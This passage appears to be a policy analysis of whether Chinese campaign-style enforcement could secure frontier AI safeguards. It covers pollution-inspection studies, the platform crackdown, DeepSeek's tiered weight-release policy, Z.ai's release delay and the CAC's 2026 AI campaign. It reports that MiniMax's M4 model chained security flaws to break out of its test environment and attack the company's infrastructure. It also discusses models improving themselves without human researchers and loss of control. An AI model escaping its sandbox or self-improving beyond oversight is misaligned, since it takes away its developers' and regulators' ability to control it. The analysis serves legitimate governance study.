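Not every study found a full relapse. Feng, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China?*, studied the same central inspections as Karplus and Wu, but across 285 cities from 2013 to 2019. The air quality index fell by about 2.7 points from an average of roughly 80, a small and barely statistically significant drop, then rose again over about three years. Levels of sulphur dioxide and coarse dust, however, stayed lower. Their sulphur dioxide results differ from Karplus and Wu's, perhaps because Karplus and Wu measured it near power plants rather than across cities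 with many other sources. Together, the two studies support the claim that most of the gain fades, but not that all of it always does.

### Zhang's cycle of laxity and crackdown

These studies follow single campaigns, but Angela Huyue Zhang's *High Wire* (2024), a book on how China regulates its big technology companies, describes a longer cycle in which officials leave an industry alone for years, crack down hard and then ease off. In an interview for Tech Policy Press' *How China Regulates Tech*, Zhang, a lawyer, explained that a model needs to look beyond the text of the law because both the law and how strictly it is enforced keep changing. Her model has three parts. Hierarchy means power is concentrated at the top, so agencies look to their superiors before they act. Volatility means policy swings between easing and tightening. Fragility means the results are unstable, since a sudden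 intervention can do damage that nobody at the top intended.

The main example is the platform crackdown of 2020 to 2022. For years regulators had let companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and Meituan grow with little interference. In November 2020 they stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate. They gave Alibaba a record antitrust fine in April 2021, and in July the CAC opened a security review of the ride-hailing company Didi, days after it had listed in New York. According to Zhang, the crackdown covered competition, data and labour. It reduced the role of private companies, expanded that of the state, and moved investors from consumer services towards the advanced technologies China needs to compete with the United States. By the spring of 2022 the economy was weak and the leadership was promising to support the platforms again.

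The crackdown had real effects, but it came late. *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, The Strategist's interview with Zhang, describes the platforms as having gained so much market power that changing the competitive landscape would now be extremely difficult. Late action could be even worse in frontier AI, because a regulator can't recall model weights that a developer published while enforcement was lax, whereas it can fine a monopolist or order it to change its contracts years after it became one.

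Zhang also argues, as quoted in The Strategist, that regulators have been lenient on AI to give Chinese companies a "competitive advantage over their American and European counterparts". The leadership wants growth and technological strength, and expects AI to bring both. On this view, officials would hesitate to start a campaign that slowed the best developers, and would quickly end it if those developers fell behind.

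The argument dates from 2024. Chinese regulators have since become stricter about several uses of AI, including AI companions, but they have not yet limited the capabilities of frontier models, where strict rules would hurt the industry most. Events since 2024 therefore mostly fit the argument. But Zhang's model does not imply that leniency will last forever. If a serious accident frightened the leadership, the same concentration of power that now protects developers could bring a sudden and very harsh crackdown. The model is more useful for predicting how such a crackdown would end than when it would begin.

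The cycle also occurs outside the technology industry and outside China. *The Campaign Enforcement Style* (2016), a chapter in a handbook of comparative law, describes Chinese regulation in general as long periods of weak enforcement interrupted by short, coercive ones, and notes that Western governments run enforcement campaigns too. It adds that regulated firms strongly influence enforcement during the weak periods, which for AI would be when developers train and release most of their models.

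### No regulator outside politics

China has no independent AI regulator that would keep enforcing a rule after politicians lost interest in it, as regulators in some countries do. The CAC and MIIT answer to the same leadership that wants faster AI development. If that leadership decided that a safety test was holding back an important model, neither agency could insist on the test. A developer's rivals and the public couldn't expect a court to insist on it either.

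The new China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) does not fill the gap. In 2024 a Party plenum called for an "AI safety supervision system", which many observers took to mean a national institute that would test frontier models. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) found that CnAISDA was more of a platform for talking to foreigners than a testing institute. It had no dedicated staff and no budget of its own.

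There is good evidence that Chinese regulators treat well-connected companies gently, and that this leads to more deaths. In *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, Fisman and Wang (2015) compared workplace deaths at companies with and without political connections. Workers at the connected companies died at two to three times the rate of workers at the others. The connected companies also had fewer reported major safety violations in years without a fatal accident, but not in years with one. Inspectors probably overlooked problems at these companies until someone died. For catastrophic AI risk, enforcement that starts only after someone dies could come far too late.

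But Fisman and Wang also found that connections mattered less in provinces where safety regulators needed to meet safety targets to win promotion, even though these regulators were no more independent than the others. China's nuclear safety regulator isn't independent of the Party either, and the country's reactors have a generally good safety record. So a dependent regulator can enforce safety rules well while its superiors want it to. The lack of independence matters most when those superiors change their minds, and with AI they would have strong economic reasons to do so.

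### Campaigns that left something behind

Dependence on the centre can even help when the local regulator is the problem. Laoganma, which makes a very popular sauce, is an important taxpayer in Guiyang. To attract its factory, the local government had signed a contract that limited what the environmental bureau could do to the company, and residents complained for years about greasy fumes. Central inspectors arrived in April 2017 and received 19 complaints about the fumes in three days. They summoned the company for talks four times that year. By the end, Laoganma had reportedly changed its technology, moved production and solved the problem.

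Shen, Wang and Zhang (2023) tell this story in *Regularized Campaigns as a New Institution for Effective Governance* and then test whether it was typical. They combined confidential government records into 16,870 yearly observations of factories in six heavy industries from 2014 to 2018. Before the central inspections, factories with a larger share of their city's industrial output broke emission standards more often. This link disappeared after the inspections and was still absent in 2018, when no inspection was under way.

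The result concerns the gap between powerful factories and the rest, which could also have closed because the rest got worse, so it does not show that total violations fell. Still, it suggests that a campaign can remove some of the protection that powerful companies enjoy, and that this effect can last after the inspectors leave.

The reason may be that factories expected the inspectors to return. The government announced only at the end of 2017 that inspections would recur, and a second round ran from 2019 to 2022. Most of the relapses that Karplus and Wu measured happened before companies had firm reason to expect another inspection. If this explanation is right, the CAC could make the effects of an AI campaign last longer by announcing from the start that it would inspect every frontier developer again the next year and the year after. This would be feasible because there are only a dozen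 or so developers.

Two other studies reach similar conclusions. In *Campaign-style enforcement and regulatory compliance*, Liu, Lo and colleagues (2015) examined the energy-saving and emissions drive under China's Five-Year Plan for 2006 to 2010. They found that campaigns can improve compliance if the government gives people a reason to cooperate and makes clear who is in charge. A commentary in the same journal issue, *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2015), pointed out that the study relied on reports from the people responsible for carrying out the policy, who had an interest in making it look successful. Dong, Ran and colleagues (2024) studied environmental officials' formal talks with those responsible for pollution between 2014 and 2016. They argue that the talks can have a lasting effect when the central government controls enforcement in practice as well as on paper. The CAC also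 uses such talks, and it can deal with the leading AI companies directly, without relying on a city government that wants to protect its largest taxpayer.

Campaigns can also produce rules and staff that outlast them. The 2019 app drive produced a list of illegal data practices that regulators could keep using, and the platform crackdown was followed by a stricter antitrust law and a larger antitrust bureau. In Kunming, the land campaign came with plans for regular site inspections and an information network for enforcement. But a demand that exists only in a campaign notice has no force once the campaign ends. That would be a serious weakness in campaigns on frontier AI, because most of what inspectors might ask for is not yet in any binding rule.

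### Which frontier safeguards might last

A power plant saves money every day it switches off its scrubber, so compliance can slip once officials stop inspecting. By contrast, a rule that blocks an AI developer from releasing a model could survive a loss of interest at the top, because the release stays blocked unless officials act to remove the rule. No one has tried this with frontier safeguards in China, so the following is an inference from how the safeguards work.

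The proposal to add dangerous-capability tests to the CAC's filing process fits this description best. Once in place, the tests would apply to each newly filed model without another campaign. They could still become a formality. Officials might accept easier tests from a favoured company, or a developer might submit an unusually cautious version of its model and change it after approval. Like filing itself, the tests would miss models that a company uses only internally.

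The effect on open weights depends heavily on how officials write the rule. If they banned new releases for six months, developers could save up their models and publish them all when the ban ended, as factories make up for lost production after a political meeting. A standing rule that every frontier model must be available only through a controlled service for six months before its weights are released would also cover future models. The registration for open releases that DeepSeek and MiniMax completed in October 2026 might be a convenient place to add such a condition. But a company that had lost six months to a foreign competitor would press hard for an exception.

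Probably only some security measures would outlast a campaign. If a campaign made developers move their most valuable weights to separate, better protected computers, they would have little reason to move them back. But somebody also has to check who logs in, remove the access of people who leave and investigate strange traffic. A busy company can quietly neglect these tasks, as some factories neglected their pollution equipment. Monitoring for misuse and reporting incidents need the same daily effort. A developer could also keep its written safety policy but stop following it.

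Limits on internal development would be the hardest to enforce. Suppose a campaign made every developer promise not to let a model improve itself without human researchers. A developer could break that promise on its own computers, without a launch that regulators could delay or a filing they could refuse, and might gain a large lead over its competitors. A loss of control could also begin during internal development, before the developer had anything to release.

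## The view that routine controls and company policies will do the work

In 2026, some Chinese developers adopted conditions on releasing their models without an enforcement campaign, and such conditions may be the safeguards most likely to outlast one. Z.ai delayed releasing a model's weights in August to test the model for safety, and in December DeepSeek published a policy that could keep some of its future weights private. People who expect routine regulation to be enough can cite these steps as early signs of how China will manage catastrophic risk. The CAC can refuse to let a dangerous service launch, officials can raise concerns with developers privately, and developers can work out the details because they know their own models best.

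In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) say they think China is moving towards a system for open weights in which developers publish ordinary models freely, the government reviews frontier models for security risks, and the most sensitive models stay inside the country.

Developers also have their own reasons to be careful. A company whose model helped someone attack a Chinese bank or power grid would face furious officials whether or not it had broken a written rule.

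### Filing as a release gate

Companies must file with the CAC before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, so the CAC can already delay a launch. Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) makes this argument in its title. The American developer Anthropic at first offered its Mythos model only to organisations it trusted, because the model was so good at finding security flaws.

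The CAC could use the filing process to limit dangerous capabilities without announcing a new rule. If a developer filed a model that was unusually good at breaking into computer networks, an official could ask for the results of its cyberattack tests, return the file with more questions, or suggest that the company weaken that capability before launch. The company would probably agree, because it would lose customers to its competitors every week it waited.

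Officials would not have to explain their decisions in much detail. According to an article on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, companies often get very little explanation when their filings fail, and the public learns of approvals mainly from periodic lists. Not having to give detailed reasons lets officials react to a new danger before anyone has written a standard for it. But it also means that other developers can't learn from a refusal what they should test, and a favoured company could get an easier review without anyone noticing.

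The CAC would also have to pick out the few models that need a close look. By April 2025 its registry held 3,739 AI tools from about 2,353 companies, and was growing by 250 to 300 tools a month. Most of these tools could not help anyone cause a catastrophe. Officials could start with the dozen or so frontier developers, although a smaller company might build something dangerous by retraining one of their open models.

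The filing requirement does not cover weights that a company publishes without offering a public service in China. Most frontier developers publish weights and also offer a service, because subscriptions and paid access bring in money. But a developer could upload the weights to a foreign website while the CAC was still reviewing the service, and people abroad could run the model before the Chinese public could. To prevent this, officials would have to ask the company to hold back the weights too.

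Routine controls also don't cover companies' internal use of their models, and a recent case at the Chinese developer MiniMax shows why this matters. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports what MiniMax found while training and testing its M4 model. The model could combine several security flaws to break out of its test environment, gain greater control of an outside computer and attack the company's own infrastructure. MiniMax strengthened its defences in response.

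### DeepSeek's policy

DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026 directly addresses open weights. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) describes a 12-page summary of an internal framework that covers four risk areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek asks what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether safeguards reduce the risk enough. A model may be able to deceive people, for example, without tending to do so.

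DeepSeek then compares the model with two reference groups, open-weight models and frontier models. The frontier group includes the leading closed models, which companies offer only through services they control. Based on this comparison, DeepSeek assigns the new model one of three levels in each risk area, regardless of its overall ranking, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

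| Level | The model's capability in a risk area | Main conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Red-line analysis, safeguards and committee approval; DeepSeek must also consider a staged release |
| L3 | Equal to or above the frontier | Red-line analysis with a documented safety margin, and committee approval |

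A red line marks a risk that DeepSeek would not accept. In a red-line analysis, staff estimate how much risk remains after the safeguards and how far it is from that line. That distance is the safety margin. At L3, DeepSeek may publish the weights only if staff find such a margin and the company records it internally.

At every level, DeepSeek tests models meant for open release without the filters that protect its online service, because those filters stay on its servers when someone downloads the weights. At L2 it must also prioritize safeguards that keep working after release. For example, removing dangerous material from the training data should make a downloaded model safer than a filter on DeepSeek's website would.

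The risk estimate has to cover how severe the harm could be, how likely it is, how uncertain the evaluators are, and what the model adds to existing dangers, both alone and cumulatively. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability.

An ethics committee of at least seven people oversees all this and must approve the weights of any L2 or L3 model. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026), the members come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee may invite outside experts. A model's evaluators must be independent of the people who manage its release, but the committee that decides includes staff from the model and product teams, who may badly want the release to go ahead.

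DeepSeek promises to state in each model's documentation that it has completed the evaluation, with a summary of the results and its reasons for release. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* points out that the company does not promise to publish the full analysis behind a safety margin, and that it relies on expert judgment rather than numerical limits. An outsider could therefore check that DeepSeek had published a statement, but would struggle to tell how wide the margin was.

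The levels also apply only when DeepSeek releases a model, either as open weights or through its website and paid access for developers. The policy commits DeepSeek to protecting its models from theft, but the levels don't limit what its researchers may do with a model they never release.

### A worked example

Suppose DeepSeek finishes a model that matches the best open-weight model in biology and the best closed models in cyberattacks, but is weaker than the best open-weight model in manipulation and loss of control. It would be at L2 for biology, L3 for cyberattacks and L1 for the other two.

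DeepSeek can't publish the weights behind a model's knowledge of biology and withhold those behind its ability to write attacks, so the model has to meet the conditions for both. DeepSeek would first turn off its online filters and test, for example, how well the model could break into a simulated hospital network. Staff would estimate what an attacker could do with a downloaded copy and compare the result with the red line. If they found no safety margin, DeepSeek would keep the weights private. It could still offer the model online, where it can block suspicious users, if the model passed a separate assessment for online use.

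If they did find a margin, DeepSeek would still have to meet the biology conditions by completing a red-line analysis, putting safeguards in place and considering a staged release before the committee made its decision.

DeepSeek could also retrain the model to make it worse at cyberattacks. A version less capable than the closed models in that area would drop to L2 there and no longer need a documented margin, though it would still need a red-line analysis.

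The same model could also drop a level while remaining just as dangerous. If American companies released much stronger closed models a month later, it would fall to L2 for cyberattacks. If another developer published the weights of a model that was better at biology, DeepSeek's model would fall to L1 for biology, where the policy doesn't call for a red-line analysis. The reasoning is that one more model adds little risk if anyone can already download a more dangerous one. This is often true, but if the stronger open model had already crossed a red line, DeepSeek's model could cross it too without a red-line analysis. The duty to consider cumulative risk might prevent that, depending on how seriously the evaluators took it.

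The L3 conditions may also rarely apply. In August 2026, Webster gave the common Silicon Valley estimate that leading Chinese open models were about six months behind the leading American ones. A company that far behind in every risk area would never reach L3. Comparing models by risk area reduces this problem, because a model can lag overall and still be at the frontier in one dangerous skill.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

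Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was such a model. Z.ai launched it as a paid service in August 2026 but said it would wait two weeks before publishing the weights, while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI as saying that, to the best of his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

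Z.ai's published tests concerned cyberattacks. CyberGym tests whether a model can find flaws in source code and trigger them. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent, compared with 83.6 percent for OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.6 Sol. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent, more than double its predecessor's 24.4 percent, while Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.5 percent. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives these figures and reports that Z.ai trained the model to find flaws but did not set out to improve its attacks so much.

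DeepSeek's levels leave a lot of room for judgment, as these scores show. Under DeepSeek's policy, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 would have been at L3 on CyberGym, where it beat the closed models, but at L2 on ExploitBench, where it fell well short of them. A company eager to publish could rely on ExploitBench, and could defend that choice because building an attack is closer to causing harm than finding a flaw.

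Z.ai said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers. Even a two-week delay can give the people who maintain such software time to repair some of these flaws before attackers get the model. But two weeks is short for repairing widely used software, and Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

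The delay also did little harm to Z.ai's business. Kimi K3's weights had appeared 11 days after its launch in July, so a two-week gap was not unusual. While the weights were private, anyone who wanted GLM-5.3 had to get it through Z.ai, which charged $18 to $168 a month for its coding subscription. Z.ai also published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, during the delay.

### MiniMax and Moonshot

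MiniMax went further with M4, launched in early December 2026. It restricted some of the model's capabilities in the public version and said it would offer them separately to a limited set of "compliant" research institutions in China. CoinLab's *MiniMax weakens M4 cyber skills, keeps cipher-cracking MIM internal* (2026), from a cryptocurrency news site, reports that the company weakened the public version's cyberattack skills and kept another model, MIM, which had broken several ciphers, for internal use and vetted researchers.

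Restricting a model's skills can protect people better than a short delay, because a downloaded copy may lack the restricted skill, though someone with enough computing power might still train the skill back in. MiniMax's caution also seems to concern attacks and code-breaking more than loss of control. In its launch announcement, MiniMax (2026) lists "RSI" (recursive self-improvement) among the tasks at which M4 excels, along with coding and chip design. TC260's newest framework mentions the same ability as a reason to worry about human control.

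Less detail is available about Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models. In October 2026 Concordia AI announced a newsletter item with the words "Kimi curbs cyber offense". Ma later named Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent among companies that had reportedly introduced new restrictions against misuse, but did not describe the restrictions. Moonshot has apparently limited help with cyberattacks, which is different from withholding weights.

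### Did officials ask for this?

There is no public evidence that officials ordered DeepSeek, Z.ai, MiniMax or Moonshot to take any of these steps. In Ma's article, Liu Wei of the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications calls the new restrictions "self-initiated". But the article ran in a state newspaper, which has reason to present Chinese companies as responsible, so the quotation is only weak evidence that officials were not involved.

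The closest thing to evidence of pressure is that the Ministry of Commerce had convened talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai by early July. Officials there also raised treating the leak or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law, according to Cheung and Wang. Z.ai delayed releasing its weights the following month. But the talks were about foreigners' access to Chinese models, and Z.ai still planned to release its model worldwide after two weeks. MiniMax's decision to reserve certain capabilities for Chinese institutions fits the ministry's concern better, though MiniMax could have decided this on its own.

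Ordinary regulation may have had some influence on DeepSeek. The company made its "AI Science and Technology Ethics Committee" responsible for approving risky weights. This may be a committee that DeepSeek set up under the April 2026 ethics review rules and then gave a more ambitious task. Foreign rules may also have influenced the company. "Systemic risk" is a term from the European Union's AI Act, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists almost the same four risk areas as DeepSeek.

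Companies also restrict access to their models to make money. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* reports that Moonshot's researchers favoured open models, while its marketing team wanted the higher revenue from closed ones. Webster thinks commercial reasons best explain why Alibaba offered the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only through its own service.

Officials could easily have given private instructions without leaving any trace. Chinese financial regulators do this often enough that bankers have a name for it, "window guidance" (窗口指导). In AI, an official might phone a developer and ask it to wait a month before publishing a model. The official would not need to cite a law, and the developer would have good reason to announce the delay as its own idea. Private guidance is quick, can fit a single model, and is easy to withdraw. A developer that receives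 it can't be sure that its competitors have received it too.

### When a rival releases first

A company can waive a policy it wrote itself. DeepSeek's committee answers to DeepSeek, and no outside body has to agree before the company changes a level or accepts a smaller margin. Liu doubts that companies will always keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit. The conflict would be sharpest if a competitor published a similar model first and began to attract DeepSeek's users.

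Chinese companies have changed their release policies under this kind of pressure before. Z.ai's flagship model was closed in 2024, but its leaders changed their minds after DeepSeek became famous by publishing its R1 model in January 2025, according to a Z.ai director in an interview quoted by Cheung and Wang. Alibaba kept its best Qwen 3.6 model closed, but soon went back to publishing the weights of its strongest models with Qwen 3.8. Neither company was abandoning a safety promise, but both cases suggest that release decisions follow the market closely. In some cases DeepSeek wouldn't have to waive its policy, because a rival's stronger open model would lower the level of DeepSeek's own model under that policy.

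Supporters of routine regulation can reply that even a temporary company policy can show what is practical, and that regulators can then make it a standard for everyone. Developers already helped write the content-security standard. Chinese scholars have also proposed tiers that resemble DeepSeek's. At a May 2026 roundtable convened by the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested that developers should only have to file basic open-source technology, but frontier technology should undergo a security assessment. Technology central to national security would in principle stay closed. Huang Li, another scholar, would bar developers from publishing any weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems.

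A standard would reduce the pressure to release first, since a developer that waited would know its competitors had to wait too. TC260 could adopt DeepSeek's practices of testing models without online filters, separating evaluators from release teams and publishing a statement for each model. It should probably not adopt the comparison with rival models. If every company's limit rose whenever another company published something more dangerous, the standard would permit the race it was meant to stop. Regulators could instead set fixed thresholds, such as a level of help with making a pathogen at which no developer may publish the weights.

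The companies' safety practices are not yet common enough to copy into a standard without difficult choices. DeepSeek has a detailed policy, Z.ai delayed one model for two weeks, and MiniMax weakened some skills in one of its models. If TC260 asked the companies to agree on a standard, they might settle for something close to Z.ai's two-week delay, which is a small burden for them.

A campaign could then be useful even to people who prefer routine regulation. Once a binding rule made the standard compulsory, inspectors could visit every frontier developer within a few months and ask for each published model's test results, committee decision and recorded safety margin. A developer that had waived its own policy to keep up with a rival would have to explain why documents were missing.

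## Whether inspectors could find violations

An inspector can easily see that a safety document is missing, but a developer with complete documents may still have run the tests badly or not at all. The CAC's 2026 Qinglang campaign against AI misuse is the best guide to what Chinese inspectors can find at AI companies. Regulators took action against thousands of AI products, and DeepSeek, Zhipu and MiniMax reported new precautions. But none of the published results concerns a test for dangerous capabilities, and the methods that worked in the campaign mostly wouldn't show whether a developer had skipped one.

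### The 2026 campaign

The CAC announced the four-month campaign on 30 April 2026. GMTEight's *The Cyberspace Administration of China deploys the special action*, an English version of the announcement, lists seven targets for each of two phases. The first phase dealt mainly with companies that build or offer AI. Local regulators were to look for unfiled models, weak safety filters, unlawful training data and missing labels on AI-generated content. They were also to look for data poisoning, which means planting false material for a model to learn or repeat. This included marketers planting web pages for chatbots to quote.

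Parts of the first phase were more relevant to catastrophic risk. They covered people who use AI to break into or damage computer networks, as well as open-source communities, the websites where developers publish models and datasets. The CAC wanted these sites to check who uploads material, review the uploads and deal promptly with "high-risk" datasets and models, but it did not define "high-risk".

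The second phase covered what people make with AI, such as fake news, impersonations, violent or sexual material, and vulgar remakes of classic novels. The whole campaign seems to have focused mainly on content. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026), the official English summary, has only one sentence about the checks on models.

As in earlier campaigns, companies had to inspect themselves first. In mid-May the Shanghai regulator met 17 platforms, including AI companies, app stores and open-source communities, and urged them to review their services and correct any problems, according to MLex's *Shanghai tightens oversight of AI platforms in national crackdown* (2026). MiniMax and other companies reported that they had improved their safety systems. In June the CAC opened a hotline and website for public tip-offs. GMTEight's *The Cyberspace Administration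 of China has opened a "Special Reporting Area"* lists 14 categories of complaint, which match the campaign's 14 targets.

The CAC published its first-phase results on 6 July. According to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), regulators had acted against more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents. They had also cleared over 6 million pieces of unlawful information, dealt with more than 26,000 accounts, and taken down over 1,300 AI goods offered for sale and nine open-source datasets.

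Local regulators used different methods. Beijing's regulator combined companies' own checks with regular patrols, technical screening and tip-offs. Guangdong's added human review, visits to companies and formal talks. Zhejiang's examined the models most closely, checking how well they screened content and whether their training data was safe. It also had companies run frequent regression tests, which check that a fix still works after later changes.

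The second-phase results followed on 2 September. 每日经济新闻's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) gives totals of 5.61 million pieces of information, more than 49,000 accounts and over 2,400 websites and apps. These totals cannot include the July ones, because the July total for pieces of information was higher.

The CAC also described seven groups of cases, with the names partly hidden. They included accounts that posted fake disaster footage, swapped celebrities' faces into videos or made disturbing cartoons for children. Only the last group concerned AI services themselves. Some of their agents produced sexual content. The CAC said services that refused to correct such problems could face warnings, fines, removal or closure.

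### What changed from 2025

The CAC had run a similar campaign a year earlier. It was announced on 30 April 2025 and scheduled for three months, according to Wininger's translation in *China Launches Special Campaign*. The first phase already had targets including unfiled models, unlawful training data, weak security, missing labels, tools that digitally undress people, and chatbots that prescribe medicine or push investments.

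By 20 June 2025, regulators had dealt with over 3,500 AI products, removed more than 960,000 items and closed over 3,700 accounts, according to Xinhua's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025). In the first phase of 2026, regulators took about four times as many actions against products, removed about six times as many items and took about seven times as many actions against accounts, in a reporting period about two weeks longer.

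The increase could mean that inspectors worked harder, that people were using far more AI, or that the CAC counted differently. The CAC did not publish how many products inspectors examined or how many violations they missed. Without those numbers, nobody can work out the chance that a given violator was caught in either year.

A large share of the 2025 total seems to have come from Shanghai. TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) reports that by 12 June the city's campaign had led to the removal of more than 820,000 posts and about 2,700 AI agents. If the national figures used the same definitions, that was about 85 percent of the posts and three quarters of the products. Such a large share is plausible because the Shanghai regulator oversees several huge platforms, including Xiaohongshu and Bilibili. A frontier campaign would also depend on a few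 local offices, mainly in Beijing, Shanghai, Zhejiang and Guangdong, and those offices would need staff who understood the tests.

The CAC can also add new dangers to its list of targets within a year, which should encourage supporters of a frontier campaign. MLex's *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security risks* (2026) identifies data poisoning and the security of AI agents as new concerns. Cyberattacks and the management of open-source models also became separate targets in 2026. The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* (2026) adds that inspectors had more law to enforce in 2026, because mandatory labelling rules had taken effect the previous September.

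### What an inspector needs to know

The violations in the campaign's large totals differ greatly in how hard they are to find. The table compares several of them with skipping a biological evaluation, which no Chinese rule yet forbids.

| Violation | What an inspector needs | What the CAC reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing filing | The service's name and the CAC's list | A target, with no separate count |
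| Missing AI label | A look at the service's output | A target, with no separate count |
| Harmful answers | A set of prompts and trained staff | Published cases of sexual content |
| Unlawful training data | The data, or the developer's records | Nine open-source datasets taken down |
| Skipped biological evaluation | Test records, the model and specialists | Nothing |

A missing filing is the easiest violation to find. According to the Guangzhou city government's guide to filing, the CAC publishes the number of each approved model in a regularly updated list. An inspector can check whether a service is on it. The main complication is that a company that builds a service on someone else's filed model needs only a simpler registration, so the inspector may have to find out which model the service uses.

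App stores can do much of this work. During the 2026 campaign, Huawei added a special check of filings and labels to its store. In 2025, the Zhejiang regulator ordered stores to remove a face-swapping app that lacked a security assessment, according to The Next Web. But formal penalties for missing registrations seem to have been rare. The Shanghai regulator reported only three in the first six weeks of the 2025 campaign.

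Large companies can't easily hide violations that users can see. Two days before the 2026 campaign began, the CAC publicly named three ByteDance products, including the video editor CapCut, that had failed to label AI-generated content, according to Trivium China (2026). Anyone could have found the missing labels by making a video and checking.

Harmful answers take more effort to find, since an inspector has to think of the right prompts, but the existing content tests give inspectors a method. Training data is harder still to check. The nine datasets were open-source, so an inspector could download them, but to check a developer's private data, officials would have to use their power to demand an explanation of it and then judge whether the explanation was honest.

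Inspectors would not discover a skipped biological evaluation by checking any existing list or running an ordinary prompt test. Suppose an inspector asks a chatbot how to make a virus more contagious and it refuses. The refusal would look the same whether the developer had spent months measuring what the model knows about virology or had only trained it to refuse such questions.

Even if experts tested the model, they might not learn whether the developer had tested it too. A dangerous result would give them good reason to ask what the developer had known, but a harmless one would not show whether the developer had been careful or just lucky. To find out, they would need the developer's records or an employee willing to talk. An employee could call the CAC's hotline, but none of its 14 categories covers skipped safety tests. The closest is probably poor management of open-source models, which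 was written for hosting sites.

### The nearest results to catastrophic risk

The published results of the 2026 campaign don't mention biological or chemical weapons, or loss of control. The closest item concerns MiniMax, which the CAC credited with identifying and blocking attempts to use its AI to write viruses and phishing software. This precaution guards against cyberattacks, but the CAC listed it, without figures, among measures that companies had taken and did not say that inspectors had found or tested it.

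MiniMax found through its own training and tests that M4 could break out of a test environment. An inspector who typed requests for malware into the public chatbot would have learned only whether the filter worked.

Measures at two other companies might be useful against worse dangers. Zhipu built a system to recheck conversations in which a user's intention changes partway through, and someone seeking help with a weapon might well begin with harmless questions. DeepSeek added checks of its training data for malicious samples that could secretly manipulate a model. Both companies presumably built these tools for more ordinary abuse, but they could extend them.

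The nine open-source datasets are harder to interpret because the CAC did not disclose what was in them. They could have contained instructions for cyberattacks, but pornography or stolen personal data seems at least as likely. The July results list no open-source *models* taken down, although the April announcement had told hosting sites to deal with high-risk ones.

### Who could run the harder tests

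China has institutions that could test for some dangerous capabilities. The most experienced is probably CAICT, a think tank under MIIT. Its November 2025 study of coding models rated two as high risk, nine as medium risk, three as low risk and one as controllable.

According to Concordia AI, people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts. In 9.5 percent of cases, the code could do real harm without any changes. The models refused fewer than 40 percent of the more sophisticated attack prompts and resisted 53.7 percent of requests to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose. These results are much more useful than a count of deleted posts because they come close to measuring what an attacker would gain. There is no public sign that any regulator acted against the developers of the two high-risk models.

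CAICT has done less on other catastrophic risks. The report it published with the coding results did not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, although CAICT's president had previously called attention to them. CAICT's testing plans for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the risks in its new benchmark, and its first results that year were about agents that run on people's own devices. CAICT has usually published results without naming the models, as Concordia AI notes, so a developer with a bad score suffers little embarrassment. Regulators might see the names in private.

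Shanghai AI Laboratory and two partners have built a harder test, PACEbench, which measures whether a model can attack realistic computer networks. The model has to work out which machines are vulnerable, combine several flaws and get past real defences. The seven frontier models in the study could exploit some single flaws but did much worse on larger networks, and none got past defences such as web application firewalls. The researchers concluded in 2025 that current models did not yet pose a significant threat in real attacks. MiniMax's experience with M4 a year later suggests that such conclusions can quickly go out of date, so an inspector would need new results for each important model.

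TC260 could turn tests like these into standards. In March 2026 it set up an AI safety working group, chaired by Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Laboratory. The vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national computer emergency team, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and a state security-evaluation centre. The group includes many of the people a frontier campaign would need. At its first meeting Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". But the priorities TC260 published in April were mostly about grading the security of AI applications, agents, companion chatbots, guardrails and personal data, and did not include a standard for dangerous-capability evaluations.

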